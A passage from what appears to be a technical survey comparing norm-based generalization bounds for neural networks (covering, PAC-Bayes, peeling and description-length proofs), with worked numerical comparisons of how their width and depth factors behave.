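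Removing the logarithm of n from the 2017 theorem in this way would require showing that a network that is hard to approximate at one scale is easy to approximate at others. The sampling argument for a single layer does not establish this, because at each scale it gives the same bound for every weight matrix in the class.

### The width logarithm in one layer

For a single layer, one can calculate the complexity directly, without covering numbers. Suppose the layer has h neurons and a weight matrix with (2,1) norm at most b. Let X be the input matrix, with one column per example, and assign an independent standard normal variable to each neuron on each example. It is enough to bound the resulting Gaussian complexity, because the Rademacher complexity is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times as large, by a lemma quoted by Chu and Raginsky.

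Write a_j for the weights of neuron j and g_j for its n random numbers. The calculation has four steps.

1. Neuron j contributes the inner product of a_j with the vector Xg_j, which is at most the length of a_j times the length of Xg_j.
2. The lengths of the a_j add up to at most b. The best choice gives all of b to the neuron with the longest Xg_j, so the maximum is exactly b times the largest of h random lengths.
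3. Each length has an expected value of at most ‖X‖, the Frobenius norm of the inputs. A change in g_j alters it by at most the spectral norm ‖X‖_σ times the size of the change. By the Gaussian concentration inequality, the length exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2‖X‖_σ²)).
4. The largest of h such lengths therefore has an expected value of at most ‖X‖ + ‖X‖_σ √(2 ln h).

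The complexity of the layer, before division by n, is thus at most

b × (‖X‖ + ‖X‖_σ √(2 ln h)).

In the 2017 proof, the logarithm of the width multiplies the whole bound. Here it appears in a second term that is added to the first. The ratio of the second term to the first is √(2 ln(h)/r), where h is the width and r is the stable rank of the input table. At width 1,000, 2 ln h is 13.8, so the second term is 12% of the first if the stable rank is 1,000. If all the inputs lie on one line through the origin, the stable rank is 1 and the second term is 3.7 times the first.

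In that extreme case the logarithm cannot be removed, at least from the complexity of the whole table. Every length is ‖X‖ times the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and the largest of 1,000 such values is about 3.4 on average.

The same result extends to classification, where the step from the output table to the n ramp losses increases distances by at most a factor of 2/γ. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, notes that a fixed map with this property increases the Gaussian complexity by at most the same factor. For a one-layer classifier with 1,000 classes, constants and logarithms therefore contribute a factor of at most 1.25 × 4.7, or 5.9, apart from the 2/γ. With the covering argument and the cutoff 1/n, the corresponding factor is 12 × 3.8 × 21, or about 950, at a million examples.

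Hidden layers are less favourable than the first layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to the next layer share a common direction. In a wide layer with random Gaussian weights, this direction accounts for about 1/π of the inputs' total squared length. Their stable rank is therefore at most about 3.1, however varied the original data are, and the logarithmic term is about twice the first term at width 1,000.

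### From one layer to many

Maurer proved a rule that makes it possible to combine such calculations over several layers without covering numbers. Let G be the Gaussian complexity of the tables that the earlier layers can produce, and D the largest distance between two of these tables. Let s be the limit on the spectral norm of the new layer. If the class includes networks with zero weights, the complexity after the new layer is at most

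C₁ × s × G + C₂ × D × R.

The first term is the complexity from the earlier layers, and the second is what the new layer adds. R measures the new layer's complexity on the difference between two tables, divided by the distance between them. C₁ and C₂ are universal constants.

Applying the one-layer calculation to the difference between two tables shows that R is at most b(1 + √(2 ln h)). The distance D is at most 2‖X‖ times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. Repeating the rule L − 1 times gives a bound on the complexity of the whole network, which is proportional to

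‖X‖ × (s_1 × … × s_L) × (1 + √(2 ln h)) × [C₁^(L−1) b_1/s_1 + … + C₁ b_(L−1)/s_(L−1) + b_L/s_L].

The bound has no logarithm of n, and the logarithm of the width appears only under a square root. If C₁ were 1, the last bracket would be the sum of the ratios b_i/s_i. This sum is never larger than the 2017 correction factor, and for identical layers it would reduce the depth factor from L^(3/2) to L.

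But Maurer calls both constants "rather large", because they accumulate the constants of the majorizing measure theorem and generic chaining, and regards the result as preliminary for that reason. If C₁ were 10, the term for the first of ten layers would include a factor of a billion. So for any fixed depth, this argument removes the logarithm of n completely but introduces a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

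Maurer asks whether a proof without majorizing measures could give smaller constants, and mentions deep learning as a possible application. Chu and Raginsky prove a similar rule directly for random signs, using Bednorz and Latała's theorem, which settled a conjecture of Talagrand. Their rule also has an unspecified universal constant in front of the inherited term, so applying it repeatedly leads to the same difficulty.

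### The PAC-Bayes proof

Shortly after the first preprint of the 2017 bound, *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gave a similar bound without using covering numbers or Rademacher complexity. PAC-Bayes theory concerns randomised predictors. One chooses a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data, and a second distribution after training. The bound on the test error depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the prior.

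Neyshabur and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero as the prior, and the same distribution shifted to the trained weights as the posterior. If every weight has standard deviation σ, the divergence is the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2σ², so a larger σ gives a smaller divergence.

The limit on σ comes from the margin. To obtain a bound for the trained network itself, and not just for a randomly perturbed copy, the noise must change every output by less than γ/4 with probability at least 1/2, on all permitted inputs at once. If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

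test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

A perturbation lemma connects the noise to the outputs. Let U_i be the noise added to A_i, and suppose its spectral norm is at most 1/L times that of A_i. The output then changes by at most

e × B × (product of the spectral norms) × (sum over the layers of ‖U_i‖_σ/‖A_i‖_σ).

The factor e appears because the perturbation can increase each layer's spectral norm by a factor of up to 1 + 1/L, and the product of these factors over all L layers, (1 + 1/L)^L, is always below e.

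The last ingredient is the size of the noise. Neyshabur and colleagues use a general tail bound for random matrices, due to Joel Tropp. It implies that with probability at least 1/2, the noise matrices of all L layers have spectral norms of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). They first rescale the layers to have equal spectral norms, then choose the largest σ that satisfies the margin condition. The resulting error term is of order

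√( [ (B²/γ²) × L²h ln(Lh) × (s_1 × … × s_L)² × (‖A_1‖_F²/s_1² + … + ‖A_L‖_F²/s_L²) + ln(Ln/δ) ] / n ),

where ‖A_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The product of spectral norms is the same as in the 2017 bound, and so is the depth factor. The L² comes from the L layers that share the margin between them, and the sum over layers contributes another L if they are alike. The square root of L³ is again L^(3/2).

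The logarithm of n is added to the main term and does not multiply the norms. For the ten-layer network with 10^12 examples and δ = 0.01, the term containing it is about 35, while the main term is in the billions. The logarithm of the width multiplies the main term, but under the square root.

### Which of the two bounds is smaller?

Without logarithms and constants, the PAC-Bayes bound is never smaller than the 2017 bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove this in two steps. In their notation, the PAC-Bayes bound replaces the spectral complexity with

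(s_1 × … × s_L) × L × [ (√h ‖A_1‖_F/s_1)² + … + (√h ‖A_L‖_F/s_L)² ]^(1/2).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the (2,1) norm of a matrix is at most √h times its Frobenius norm. By Jensen's inequality, (Σ α_i^(2/3))^(3/2) ≤ L (Σ α_i²)^(1/2) for any non-negative numbers α_1, …, α_L. Together these inequalities give the claim. Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the final 2017 bound is strictly better than theirs. For networks with dense weights, their bound had been better than the one in the first preprint, which used an entrywise norm.

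The two bounds coincide if all layers are alike and all rows have the same length, as in the ten-layer example, where both expressions equal 2,000. If each matrix has only four non-zero rows, the 2017 expression falls to 126 while the PAC-Bayes expression stays at 2,000.

Logarithms and constants can reverse the ranking of the two bounds. With the constants in the published proof and norms known in advance, the PAC-Bayes error term for the ten-layer network falls below 1 at about 6 × 10^11 examples. The 2017 bound, as published, requires 2,500 times as many examples to fall below 1.

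The width logarithm in the PAC-Bayes bound is also avoidable. It comes from Tropp's inequality, which covers sums of arbitrary fixed matrices with random coefficients. The logarithm is necessary for some of these sums, such as a diagonal matrix with h independent normal entries, whose spectral norm is the largest of the h absolute values and grows as √(2 ln h). But for a full matrix of independent normal entries, a standard result bounds the expected spectral norm by 2σ√h.

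Changing a matrix changes its spectral norm by at most the Frobenius norm of the change, so Gaussian concentration also applies here. With probability at least 1/2, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm below σ(2√h + √(2 ln(2L))). In the example this is 66σ, compared with 146σ from the general inequality. Up to constants, the factor h ln(Lh) in the bound becomes h + ln L, and ln L is negligible unless the depth is exponential in the width.

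The table shows how many examples each version needs before its error term falls below 1 for the ten-layer network, with all norms known in advance.

| Version | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2017 bound as published | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| 2017 bound with the best cutoff and the derived width logarithm | 3 × 10^12 |
| PAC-Bayes bound as published | 6 × 10^11 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with the sharper norm of the noise | 1.2 × 10^11 |
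| Main term without constants or logarithms | 4 × 10^6 |

No logarithm multiplies the main term in the fourth row, so numerical constants account for the remaining gap between that row and four million. Both logarithms are therefore artefacts in the version of the theorem that uses √h times the Frobenius norm. None of the works discussed here removes both from the full theorem, which has (2,1) norms and a depth factor of L^(3/2).

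### A PAC-Bayes refinement from 2026

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) vary the amount of noise across directions in weight space. Neyshabur and colleagues add the same amount to every weight, although some weights affect the output far more than others. Yi and colleagues describe the network's sensitivity to its weights by a matrix and choose the noise covariance that minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence, which puts less noise in the directions to which the output is sensitive.

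The first theorem of Yi and colleagues treats all directions within a layer alike and contains no ln(Lh). But it has h² where the earlier bound has h ln(Lh), because the proof controls the Frobenius norm of the noise instead of its spectral norm. For an h × h matrix of independent normal entries with standard deviation σ, the Frobenius norm is about σh, while the spectral norm is only about 2σ√h. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their result is looser for wide networks. In the ten-layer example, it multiplies the required sample size by about 109, ignoring constants. It would improve on the earlier bound only if h were smaller than ln(Lh), which at width 10 would require more than 2,200 layers. The standard bound on the spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix removes the same logarithm without adding a factor of h.

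A second theorem replaces h ln(Lh) with the number of classes K, which would be a large improvement for a wide network with few classes. The idea is that the output has only K coordinates, so to first order only K directions in each layer's weight space can affect it, and so noise in all other directions should be harmless.

The proof has two weak points. First, it replaces the change in the output with its first-order Taylor approximation and drops the remainder. In the ten-layer example with ten classes, the proof's choice of σ produces noise whose spectral norm is about 9% of each layer's own, and this share grows with √h. It is not obvious that the remainder can be ignored when all ten layers have noise of that size. Second, the K sensitive directions depend on the input, but the margin condition must hold for all inputs simultaneously. Until a proof fixes both, the second theorem does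 not establish that K can replace the width.

### A logarithm that must stay

Vardi and colleagues proved that a logarithm of the width is necessary for convolutional networks with one hidden layer and max-pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to many patches of the input, and max-pooling keeps only the largest response. The width h is the number of patches.

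Let S be the limit on the spectral norm of the hidden layer's weight matrix, and suppose every patch has length at most B. Their Theorem 7 states that the Rademacher complexity is at most ε once the number of examples reaches a constant times

(SB/ε)² × ln²(n) × ln(nh).

Theorem 8 shows that, for suitable inputs and patches, the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε is at least ¼ (SB/ε)² log₂ h. The two results have the same dependence on the norms and the width, and differ only by constants and logarithms of the sample size.

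The construction behind the lower bound encodes the desired labels in the filter. Let h = 2^p, and let each of the p inputs be a p-dimensional array with three positions along every axis. The patches are the 2^p sub-arrays with two positions along every axis. Input i is zero except for a 1 at the position whose ith coordinate is 3 and whose other coordinates are all 2.

A filter with a single 1 at position (y_1 + 1, …, y_p + 1) produces the labels y_1 to y_p, each 0 or 1. With p = 2, the inputs are two 3 × 3 images, one with its 1 at row 3, column 2 and the other with its 1 at row 2, column 3. For the labels (1, 0), the filter has its 1 at row 2, column 1.

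Sliding this filter to the lower right corner of the first image aligns its 1 with the image's 1, so the output is 1. In the second image the 1 is in column 3, but the filter's 1 can reach only columns 1 and 2, so every response is 0. The same argument works for every pattern and every p, so the network can assign all possible labels to p = log₂ h inputs, with outputs half a unit above or below ½.

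The spectral norm of the weight matrix is 1, because each row contains a single 1 and no two rows have it in the same column. The extra capacity comes from max-pooling, which can select any of the h patches. The argument does not depend on the ReLU's corner at zero, and it also works for smooth activation functions that grow at least linearly from zero.

The 2017 theorem permits max-pooling, but this lower bound does not show that the theorem's logarithm of the width is necessary. The weight matrix in the construction has h rows of length 1, so its (2,1) norm is h. With 1,024 patches, the squared spectral complexity is about a million, while the construction labels only ten inputs in every possible way. The 2017 bound would be far above the lower bound even without its logarithms. The lower bound shows that a logarithm is necessary in sharper bounds that depend on the spectral norm alone.

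The construction also needs inputs of very high dimension. With 1,024 patches, each input has 3^10 = 59,049 coordinates. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether fewer examples are enough when the dimension is smaller.

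## Can controlling Frobenius norms remove the depth factor?

The covering and PAC-Bayes proofs both give a depth factor of L^(3/2). Peeling, an older technique that removes one layer at a time, can reduce this factor to √L and often removes it entirely, without adding a logarithm of the width or the sample size. But the resulting bounds contain the product of the layers' Frobenius norms instead of the product of their spectral norms. The Frobenius product can be far larger, and the gap usually grows exponentially with depth.

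### Peeling one layer at a time

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks by induction on the depth. Let F_i be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i, and P the product F_1 × F_2 × … × F_L. Suppose the network has a single output, so that its last layer is one row of weights. The complexity depends on the signed sum of the outputs, in which each output is multiplied by the random sign of its example. For given signs, the largest value this sum can take over choices of the last row is F_L times the length of the signed sum of the last hidden layer's output vectors, so the last layer's weights no longer appear.

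Each further step removes a weight matrix and a ReLU. The weight matrix again contributes its Frobenius norm. The ReLU contributes a factor of 2, because the remaining quantity is a length, which is large whether the signed sum is a large positive or a large negative number. The proof bounds the two cases separately and adds the results. After all the layers, the bound on the complexity is of order

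2^(L−1) × P × B/√n.

The width does not appear, but the factor of 2 per layer makes the bound exponential in the depth even if every Frobenius norm is 1. In the ten-layer example, where every Frobenius norm is 2, P is 1,024 and the additional factor is 512.

Limiting the length of each neuron's weight vector separately is less restrictive than limiting the Frobenius norm of the whole layer. But Neyshabur and colleagues show that networks with three or more layers that satisfy only the per-neuron limit can fit arbitrarily many points if they are wide enough.

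For activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), the positive and negative cases are the same, and the 2015 paper proves a bound without the factor of 2 when the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's weights is bounded. The ReLU lacks this symmetry. The paper leaves open whether its exponential factor is avoidable, but gives an example to show that the induction cannot avoid it. The example has three data points and a class whose output vectors are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and all mixtures of the two. Half the first vector minus half the second is (½, −½, 0), which the ReLU turns into (½, 0, 0). Adding this vector to the class increases its complexity by a factor of 13/12. An induction that must allow for a fixed factor above 1 at every layer gives a bound that is exponential in the depth.

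### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues found a way to keep the factor of 2 per layer but make it almost harmless. They apply the peeling argument to an exponential function of the signed sum and take a logarithm at the end. By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

n × complexity ≤ (1/λ) × ln E[ max exp(λ × signed sum of outputs) ],

where E is the average over the random signs and the maximum runs over all networks in the class. Peeling L layers multiplies the expected value inside the logarithm by at most 2^L, and the logarithm turns this into a term L ln 2 that is added to the rest.

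This works only if one can peel a layer without leaving the exponential. Their Lemma 1 establishes that. Let f range over the functions that the earlier layers can compute, let A be the next weight matrix, with Frobenius norm at most F, and let g be any non-negative, increasing and convex function. Then

E[ max g(‖Σ ε_i σ(A f(x_i))‖) ] ≤ 2 × E[ max g(F × ‖Σ ε_i f(x_i)‖) ],

where the ε_i are the random signs, σ is the ReLU and the sums run over the n examples. The proof has four steps.

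1. Write the weights of neuron j as a length times a direction u_j. The ReLU lets the length pass through, so the squared norm on the left is a sum over the neurons of (length)² × (Σ ε_i σ(u_j · f(x_i)))². The squared lengths add up to at most F². The maximum therefore gives all the weight to one neuron, and the norm becomes F × |Σ ε_i σ(u · f(x_i))| for the best direction u.
2. Since g is non-negative, g(|z|) ≤ g(z) + g(−z). Flipping all the random signs exchanges the two terms without changing the distribution, so both have the same expected maximum. This is the source of the factor of 2.
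3. No absolute value remains, so a contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand removes the ReLU at no further cost.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of u with Σ ε_i f(x_i) is at most the length of that sum.

Applying the lemma to every layer, with an exponential as g, gives

n × complexity ≤ (1/λ) × ln( 2^L × E[exp(λZ)] ), where Z = P × ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖.

The weights now appear only through P, and Z depends only on the signs and the inputs. Its mean is at most P‖X‖, by the same calculation as for linear predictors. Flipping the sign of example i changes Z by at most 2P‖x_i‖, and a standard concentration result then implies that Z has Gaussian-like tails with a standard deviation of at most P‖X‖. The bound becomes

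P‖X‖ + (L ln 2)/λ + λP²‖X‖²/2.

A small λ makes the depth term large, while a large λ makes the fluctuations of Z count for more. The best choice, λ = √(2L ln 2)/(P‖X‖), gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

complexity ≤ (√(2L ln 2) + 1) × P × B/√n.

The factor in brackets is 4.7 for ten layers, compared with 512 for 2^(L−1), and 12.8 for a hundred layers, compared with about 6 × 10^29. The improvement is this large because Z has thin tails, so an event with probability 2^(−L) is only about √(2L ln 2) standard deviations from the mean.

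A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce the 2^L factor even further. But the proof must also bound the expected value of that function applied to the length of the signed sum, and Golowich and colleagues note that this becomes difficult beyond exponential growth.

The theorem contains no logarithm of the width or the sample size, because the proof uses neither covering numbers nor Dudley's integral. It also extends easily to norms that are known only after training. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make all their Frobenius norms equal without changing the product of the norms or the function the network computes. The grid of possible norms therefore needs only one axis, for P, whereas the 2017 proof needs two for every layer. If each grid value is twice the previous one, rounding at most doubles the bound.

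### Where the proof needs the ReLU

The first step of the lemma requires positive homogeneity, which lets us factor the norm of a neuron's weight vector out of the ReLU. Without it, spreading the weight over many neurons can give a larger supremum than concentrating it in one.

An activation function could match the ReLU up to 1 and then stay at 1. Suppose the Frobenius norm is limited to F = 10, the input has length 1, and every neuron's weight vector points towards the input. A single neuron with weights of length 10 then outputs 1. A hundred neurons with weights of length 1 also satisfy the limit, but each outputs 1, so their output vector has length 10.

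The requirement disappears if one limits the sum of the absolute weights of each neuron instead of the Frobenius norm. The proof then tracks a vector's largest coordinate, which already comes from a single neuron, instead of the vector's length. For this norm, Golowich and colleagues obtain a factor of order √(L + ln d), where d is the number of input coordinates.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) later extended the exponential argument to ReLU networks with skip connections and max-pooling. If the largest pool has K inputs, the depth factor is of order √(L ln(5K)), so a factor of √L remains.

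There is evidence that this √L factor is not always necessary. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) gives an upper bound with the factor √(L + 1 + ln d) and a lower bound that does not depend on L. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study ReLU networks of unlimited width in which the absolute values of each neuron's weights have a bounded sum. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove that adding any number of layers enlarges the class by at most a constant factor, so the complexity does not grow with depth. For higher-dimensional inputs, their general upper bound still grows roughly as √L.

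### Deep networks with a layer close to rank one

Golowich and colleagues also use a different idea to prove bounds without any depth factor when the Frobenius norms are not much larger than the spectral norms. If the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ and the product of the Frobenius norms is at most P, then the product over all layers of the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at most P/Γ. Each ratio is at least 1, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (P/Γ)^(1/r).

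If r is large, this number is close to 1. A matrix whose Frobenius norm barely exceeds its spectral norm has one dominant singular value, so it is close to a rank-one matrix. For example, if a thousand-layer network has P/Γ = 1,024, the same value as the ten-layer network, then some layer has a ratio of at most 1.007, and that layer's second singular value is less than 12% of its largest.

Theorem 3 replaces that layer with its best rank-one approximation. The change in the output is at most

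B × (s_1 × … × s_L) × √(4 ln(P/Γ)/r),

where s_i is the spectral norm of layer i. The theorem covers every Schatten p-norm with finite p, and this is the case p = 2. It says nothing for p = ∞, because the ratio of the spectral norm to itself is always 1.

The output of a rank-one layer is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number. The modified network therefore consists of at most r layers with one output, followed by a function of one variable. However many layers compute this function, its slope is limited by the product of their spectral norms. The metric entropy of the class of one-variable functions with limited slope grows only as 1/ε. Theorem 4 shows that composing a class with all such functions multiplies its complexity by at most a constant times the slope limit times (ln n)^(3/2), and adds a term of order 1/√n. One factor of ln n comes from Dudley's integral, at the same borderline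 rate as in the 2017 proof. The remaining √(ln n) comes from converting Gaussian complexity into Rademacher complexity.

Theorem 5 combines the two steps. The complexity of a network with r layers increases as √(r/n), while the error of the rank-one replacement decreases as 1/√r. Since r is free, one can choose the value that balances them, and the actual depth L then drops out. For Frobenius norms and a loss with slope at most 1/γ, this gives Corollary 1, a bound of order

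(BP/γ) × min{ (ln n)^(3/4) × √(ln(P/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) }.

The balancing step in the proof gives the fourth root of ln(P/Γ), which is smaller than the published square root whenever the logarithm exceeds 1.

### How useful is independence from depth?

The depth-independent term decreases only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the depth-dependent term. Even if ln(P/Γ) were only 1, the network would need more than 51,000 layers for the depth-independent term to be the smaller one at a million examples.

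Most of that number comes from the logarithm of n, which can be avoided for a ReLU network with one output and no bias terms. Such a network is positively homogeneous, so the function of one variable that follows the rank-one layer is a straight line on each side of zero. Two slopes determine this function, so the proof need not cover all functions of bounded slope. Without the logarithm, the threshold falls to about √n layers, or a thousand, ignoring constants. The n^(−1/4) rate remains because it comes from balancing the rank-one error against the depth of the shallower network.

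The term ln(P/Γ) can also bring the depth back, since it equals L ln 2 if every layer's Frobenius norm is twice its spectral norm. The term stays constant only if the typical layer approaches rank one as the network gets deeper. Golowich and colleagues describe the assumption of bounded products as quite restrictive in practice, and present the result as proof that some limit on norms leads to independence from size. Their test case was a network with a single neuron in every layer, whose complexity clearly should not depend on its depth.

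Corollary 2 applies the same method to the 2017 bound. Suppose the ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm is at most K in every layer. With Frobenius norms in the assumption about P, the bound is of order

(B K × ln h × ln n / γ) × (s_1 × … × s_L) × min{ (ln n × ln(P/Γ))^(3/8) / n^(1/8), L^(3/2)/√n }.

Here the Frobenius norms appear only inside a logarithm, and the product in front consists of spectral norms, as in the 2017 theorem. But the rate is even slower, because the 2017 bound grows faster with r, which forces a worse compromise. Halving the first term in the minimum takes 256 times as many examples. Using trace norms instead of Frobenius norms improves the rate to n^(−1/5), but requires controlling the product of trace norms.

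If K = 63.2, as in the ten-layer example, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the depth-independent bound falls below 1 at K^8 examples, or about 2.6 × 10^14. The bound with L^(3/2) does so at K²L³, or about 4,000 × L³. The depth-independent bound therefore requires fewer examples only when the network has more than K² layers, or about 4,000. Both corollaries show that a depth factor can be avoided when the norms are sufficiently restricted, but neither improves the bound for a network of ordinary depth.

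### Sellke's refinement

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the concentration step to remove the √L factor in many cases while keeping the 1/√n rate. Golowich and colleagues peel all the layers, then estimate the fluctuations of the remaining expression, which contains the full product of Frobenius norms. Sellke peels the layers in blocks and applies concentration after each block, where the spectral norms give a better estimate of the fluctuations.

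Let Z_d be the largest possible length of the signed sum of layer d's output vectors, over all permitted weights in the first d layers. Flipping the sign of example i changes Z_d by at most twice the length of layer d's output on that example. Spectral norms limit this length to s_1 × … × s_d × ‖x_i‖. Z_d therefore fluctuates in proportion to the product of the spectral norms, although its mean may be much larger.

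Define ρ_d as the product of the first d spectral norms divided by the product of the first d Frobenius norms, with ρ_0 = 1. Peeling k layers inside an exponential, from layer d + k down to layer d, and then choosing the best λ gives

E[Z_(d+k)]/(F_1 × … × F_(d+k)) ≤ E[Z_d]/(F_1 × … × F_d) + √(2k ln 2) × ρ_d × ‖X‖.

A single block of all L layers has d = 0 and reproduces the √L of the earlier theorem. With several blocks, each block's contribution includes a factor of ρ_d, which can only fall as d increases. Layers far from the input therefore contribute little.

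It remains to choose the blocks. If a new block begins each time ρ_d has halved, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the costs add up to at most a constant times √(ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_(L−1)) × ‖X‖. The complexity is then at most a constant times

P × B × √(ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_(L−1)) / √n.

Every ρ_d is at most 1, so the sum is at most L and, up to a constant, the bound is never worse than the earlier one. If every layer has a stable rank of at least 4, each ρ_d is at most half the previous one, so the sum stays below 2 at any depth. With a stable rank of only 1.1 in every layer, the sum still stays below 22.

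Sellke's bound gives no improvement if every layer has rank one, because the spectral and Frobenius norms are then equal, so each ρ_d is 1 and the sum is L. But if such a ReLU network has no bias terms, its first layer reduces the input to one number, and the later layers only multiply that number by one of two slopes, depending on its sign. The complexity of these networks is of order PB/√n at any depth, so the √L that remains in Sellke's bound is an artefact in this case. The hard cases are those where many early layers are close to rank one but not exactly of rank one.

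### Frobenius or spectral norms?

In the ten-layer example, Sellke's sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512, or about 2. The next table shows the number that multiplies B/(γ√n) in each bound, without constants and logarithms. The last column repeats the calculation with a Frobenius norm of 10 in every layer, which raises the stable rank from 4 to 100.

| Bound | Frobenius norm 2 | Frobenius norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
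| Peeling with a factor of 2 per layer (2015) | 524,000 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Peeling inside an exponential | 3,240 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Sellke's refinement | 1,450 | 1 × 10^10 |
| 2017 bound with (2,1) norms | 2,000 | 10,000 |

With a Frobenius norm of 2, Sellke's bound is the smallest and would fall below 1 at about 2.1 million examples, compared with four million for the 2017 bound. With a Frobenius norm of 10, the order of the bounds reverses completely. Each layer's norm ratio is then five times as large, and so is the 2017 correction factor, which contains the sum of the ratios, whereas the Frobenius bounds contain their product, which grows by a factor of 5^10, or nearly ten million.

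Constants and logarithms favour the Frobenius bounds. In a two-class version of the network, the last layer is a single row of length 1 and the sign of the output decides the class. If the other layers each have a Frobenius norm of 2, P is 512, and the error term from Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues, with all its constants, falls below 1 at about 23 million examples. The 2017 bound needs about 2 × 10^14 with its published constants and logarithms, and about 5 × 10^11 even with the better cutoff and the smaller width logarithm. With a Frobenius norm of 10, however, the 2017 bound needs fewer examples despite its constants, about 7 × 10^15 compared with 9 × 10^19.

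For networks with identical layers and rows of equal length, we can calculate the stable rank r at which Sellke's bound equals the 2017 bound. The product of Frobenius norms is r^(L/2) times the product of spectral norms, while the 2017 correction factor is L^(3/2) × √(hr). Setting these two factors equal at width 1,000, again without constants and logarithms, gives the following values of r.

| Depth | Stable rank at which the two bounds are equal |
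|---|---|
| 3 | 158 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 1.4 |

Below these values, the Frobenius bound is smaller. A three-layer network can benefit from it even with a fairly high stable rank, but a fifty-layer network benefits only if its layers are close to rank one. If most of the weight is in a few neurons, the (2,1) norms shrink and the thresholds fall further. In the earlier variant with four non-zero rows per matrix, the 2017 factor is 126, while the Frobenius product is still 1,024.

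Layers with random weights are far above the thresholds for deep networks. In a layer of width 1,000 with independent normal weights, the Frobenius norm is about 16 times the spectral norm and the stable rank is about 250. For ten such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is about 10^12 times the product of spectral norms, whereas the 2017 correction factor is about 16,000. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) similarly criticises bounds that use the norm of the weights measured from zero, because this norm can grow as the square root of the width.

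The 2017 bound can avoid part of this problem through its reference matrices, but the peeling bounds cannot. If a residual network has ten layers, each close to the identity matrix and with a Frobenius norm of about 31.6, the product of the norms is about 31.6^10, or 10^15, even though the network hardly changes its input. Simply replacing each Frobenius norm with a distance from a reference matrix is not a safe fix. Magen and Shamir (2023) show in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that when only this distance is controlled, the required sample size can behave quite differently from what single-output linear predictors would suggest.

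## Can the width and depth factors shrink while spectral norms are kept?

The peeling bounds shrink the depth factor and avoid the (2,1) norms, but they replace the spectral norms with Frobenius norms. Other proofs keep the spectral norms and reduce the correction factor. One tightens the bound by up to a factor of √h for smooth activation functions, but its constants grow exponentially with depth. Others reduce the depth factor to L, or to √L if the product of the spectral norms stays bounded. These bounds come from counting weights, so they depend on the size of the network, or on the rank or sparsity of its weight matrices.

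### Random descriptions of a layer

Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, measure the richness of a function class by the number of bits needed to describe each function with a random approximation. A random vector is a σ-estimator of a vector x if its mean is x and its variance along every direction is at most σ². The approximate description length of a class is the number of bits that suffice to describe, for each function in the class, a random function whose value at every input is a 1-estimator of the true value. Averaging k independent descriptions divides the variance by k and takes k times as many bits, so an accuracy of ε takes 1/ε² times the description length. This gives a bound on the metric entropy.

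Daniely and Granot sketch a weight matrix with Frobenius norm at most F by picking one entry at random, favouring large entries. They divide it by the probability of picking it, round the result at random to a neighbouring integer without changing the mean, and set all other entries to zero. The mean of the sketch is the original matrix. On an input of length 1, the variance of the sketch's output along any direction is at most 2F² + ¼, so averaging about 2F² sketches reduces the variance to at most 1, which makes the average a 1-estimator. Each sketch takes O(log(hF)) bits to describe.

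The 2017 proof also samples single entries, but it requires the whole error vector to be short, whereas a σ-estimator only limits the error along each direction separately. If the error is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, its total length can be about 32 even though no direction has a standard deviation above 1. For a layer with the weights of the ten-layer example, with F = 2, and inputs of squared length 1,000, the 2017 argument needs four million draws to bring the length of the error down to 1. About 8,250 sketches are enough for a variance of 1 along every direction.

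The weaker requirement is enough because it survives multiplication by the next weight matrix. A matrix with spectral norm s multiplies the standard deviation along any direction by at most s. Suppose the earlier layers supply an estimate of the hidden vector x with variance at most 1/k₁ along each direction, and the next matrix is an average of k₂ sketches. The variance of the product along any direction is then at most

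(2F² + 1)/k₂ × (‖x‖² + h/k₁) + s²/k₁.

The first term is the error from the new layer, and the second is the error inherited from the earlier layers. There is no cross term because the sketches are unbiased for any estimate of x. Errors from different layers are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, whereas the 2017 proof has to allow for errors that point in the same direction.

The width enters through h/k₁, the squared length of the noise in the estimate of x. Keeping the variance at 1 requires k₂ to be of order (h + ‖x‖²)F².

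### How much width does this save?

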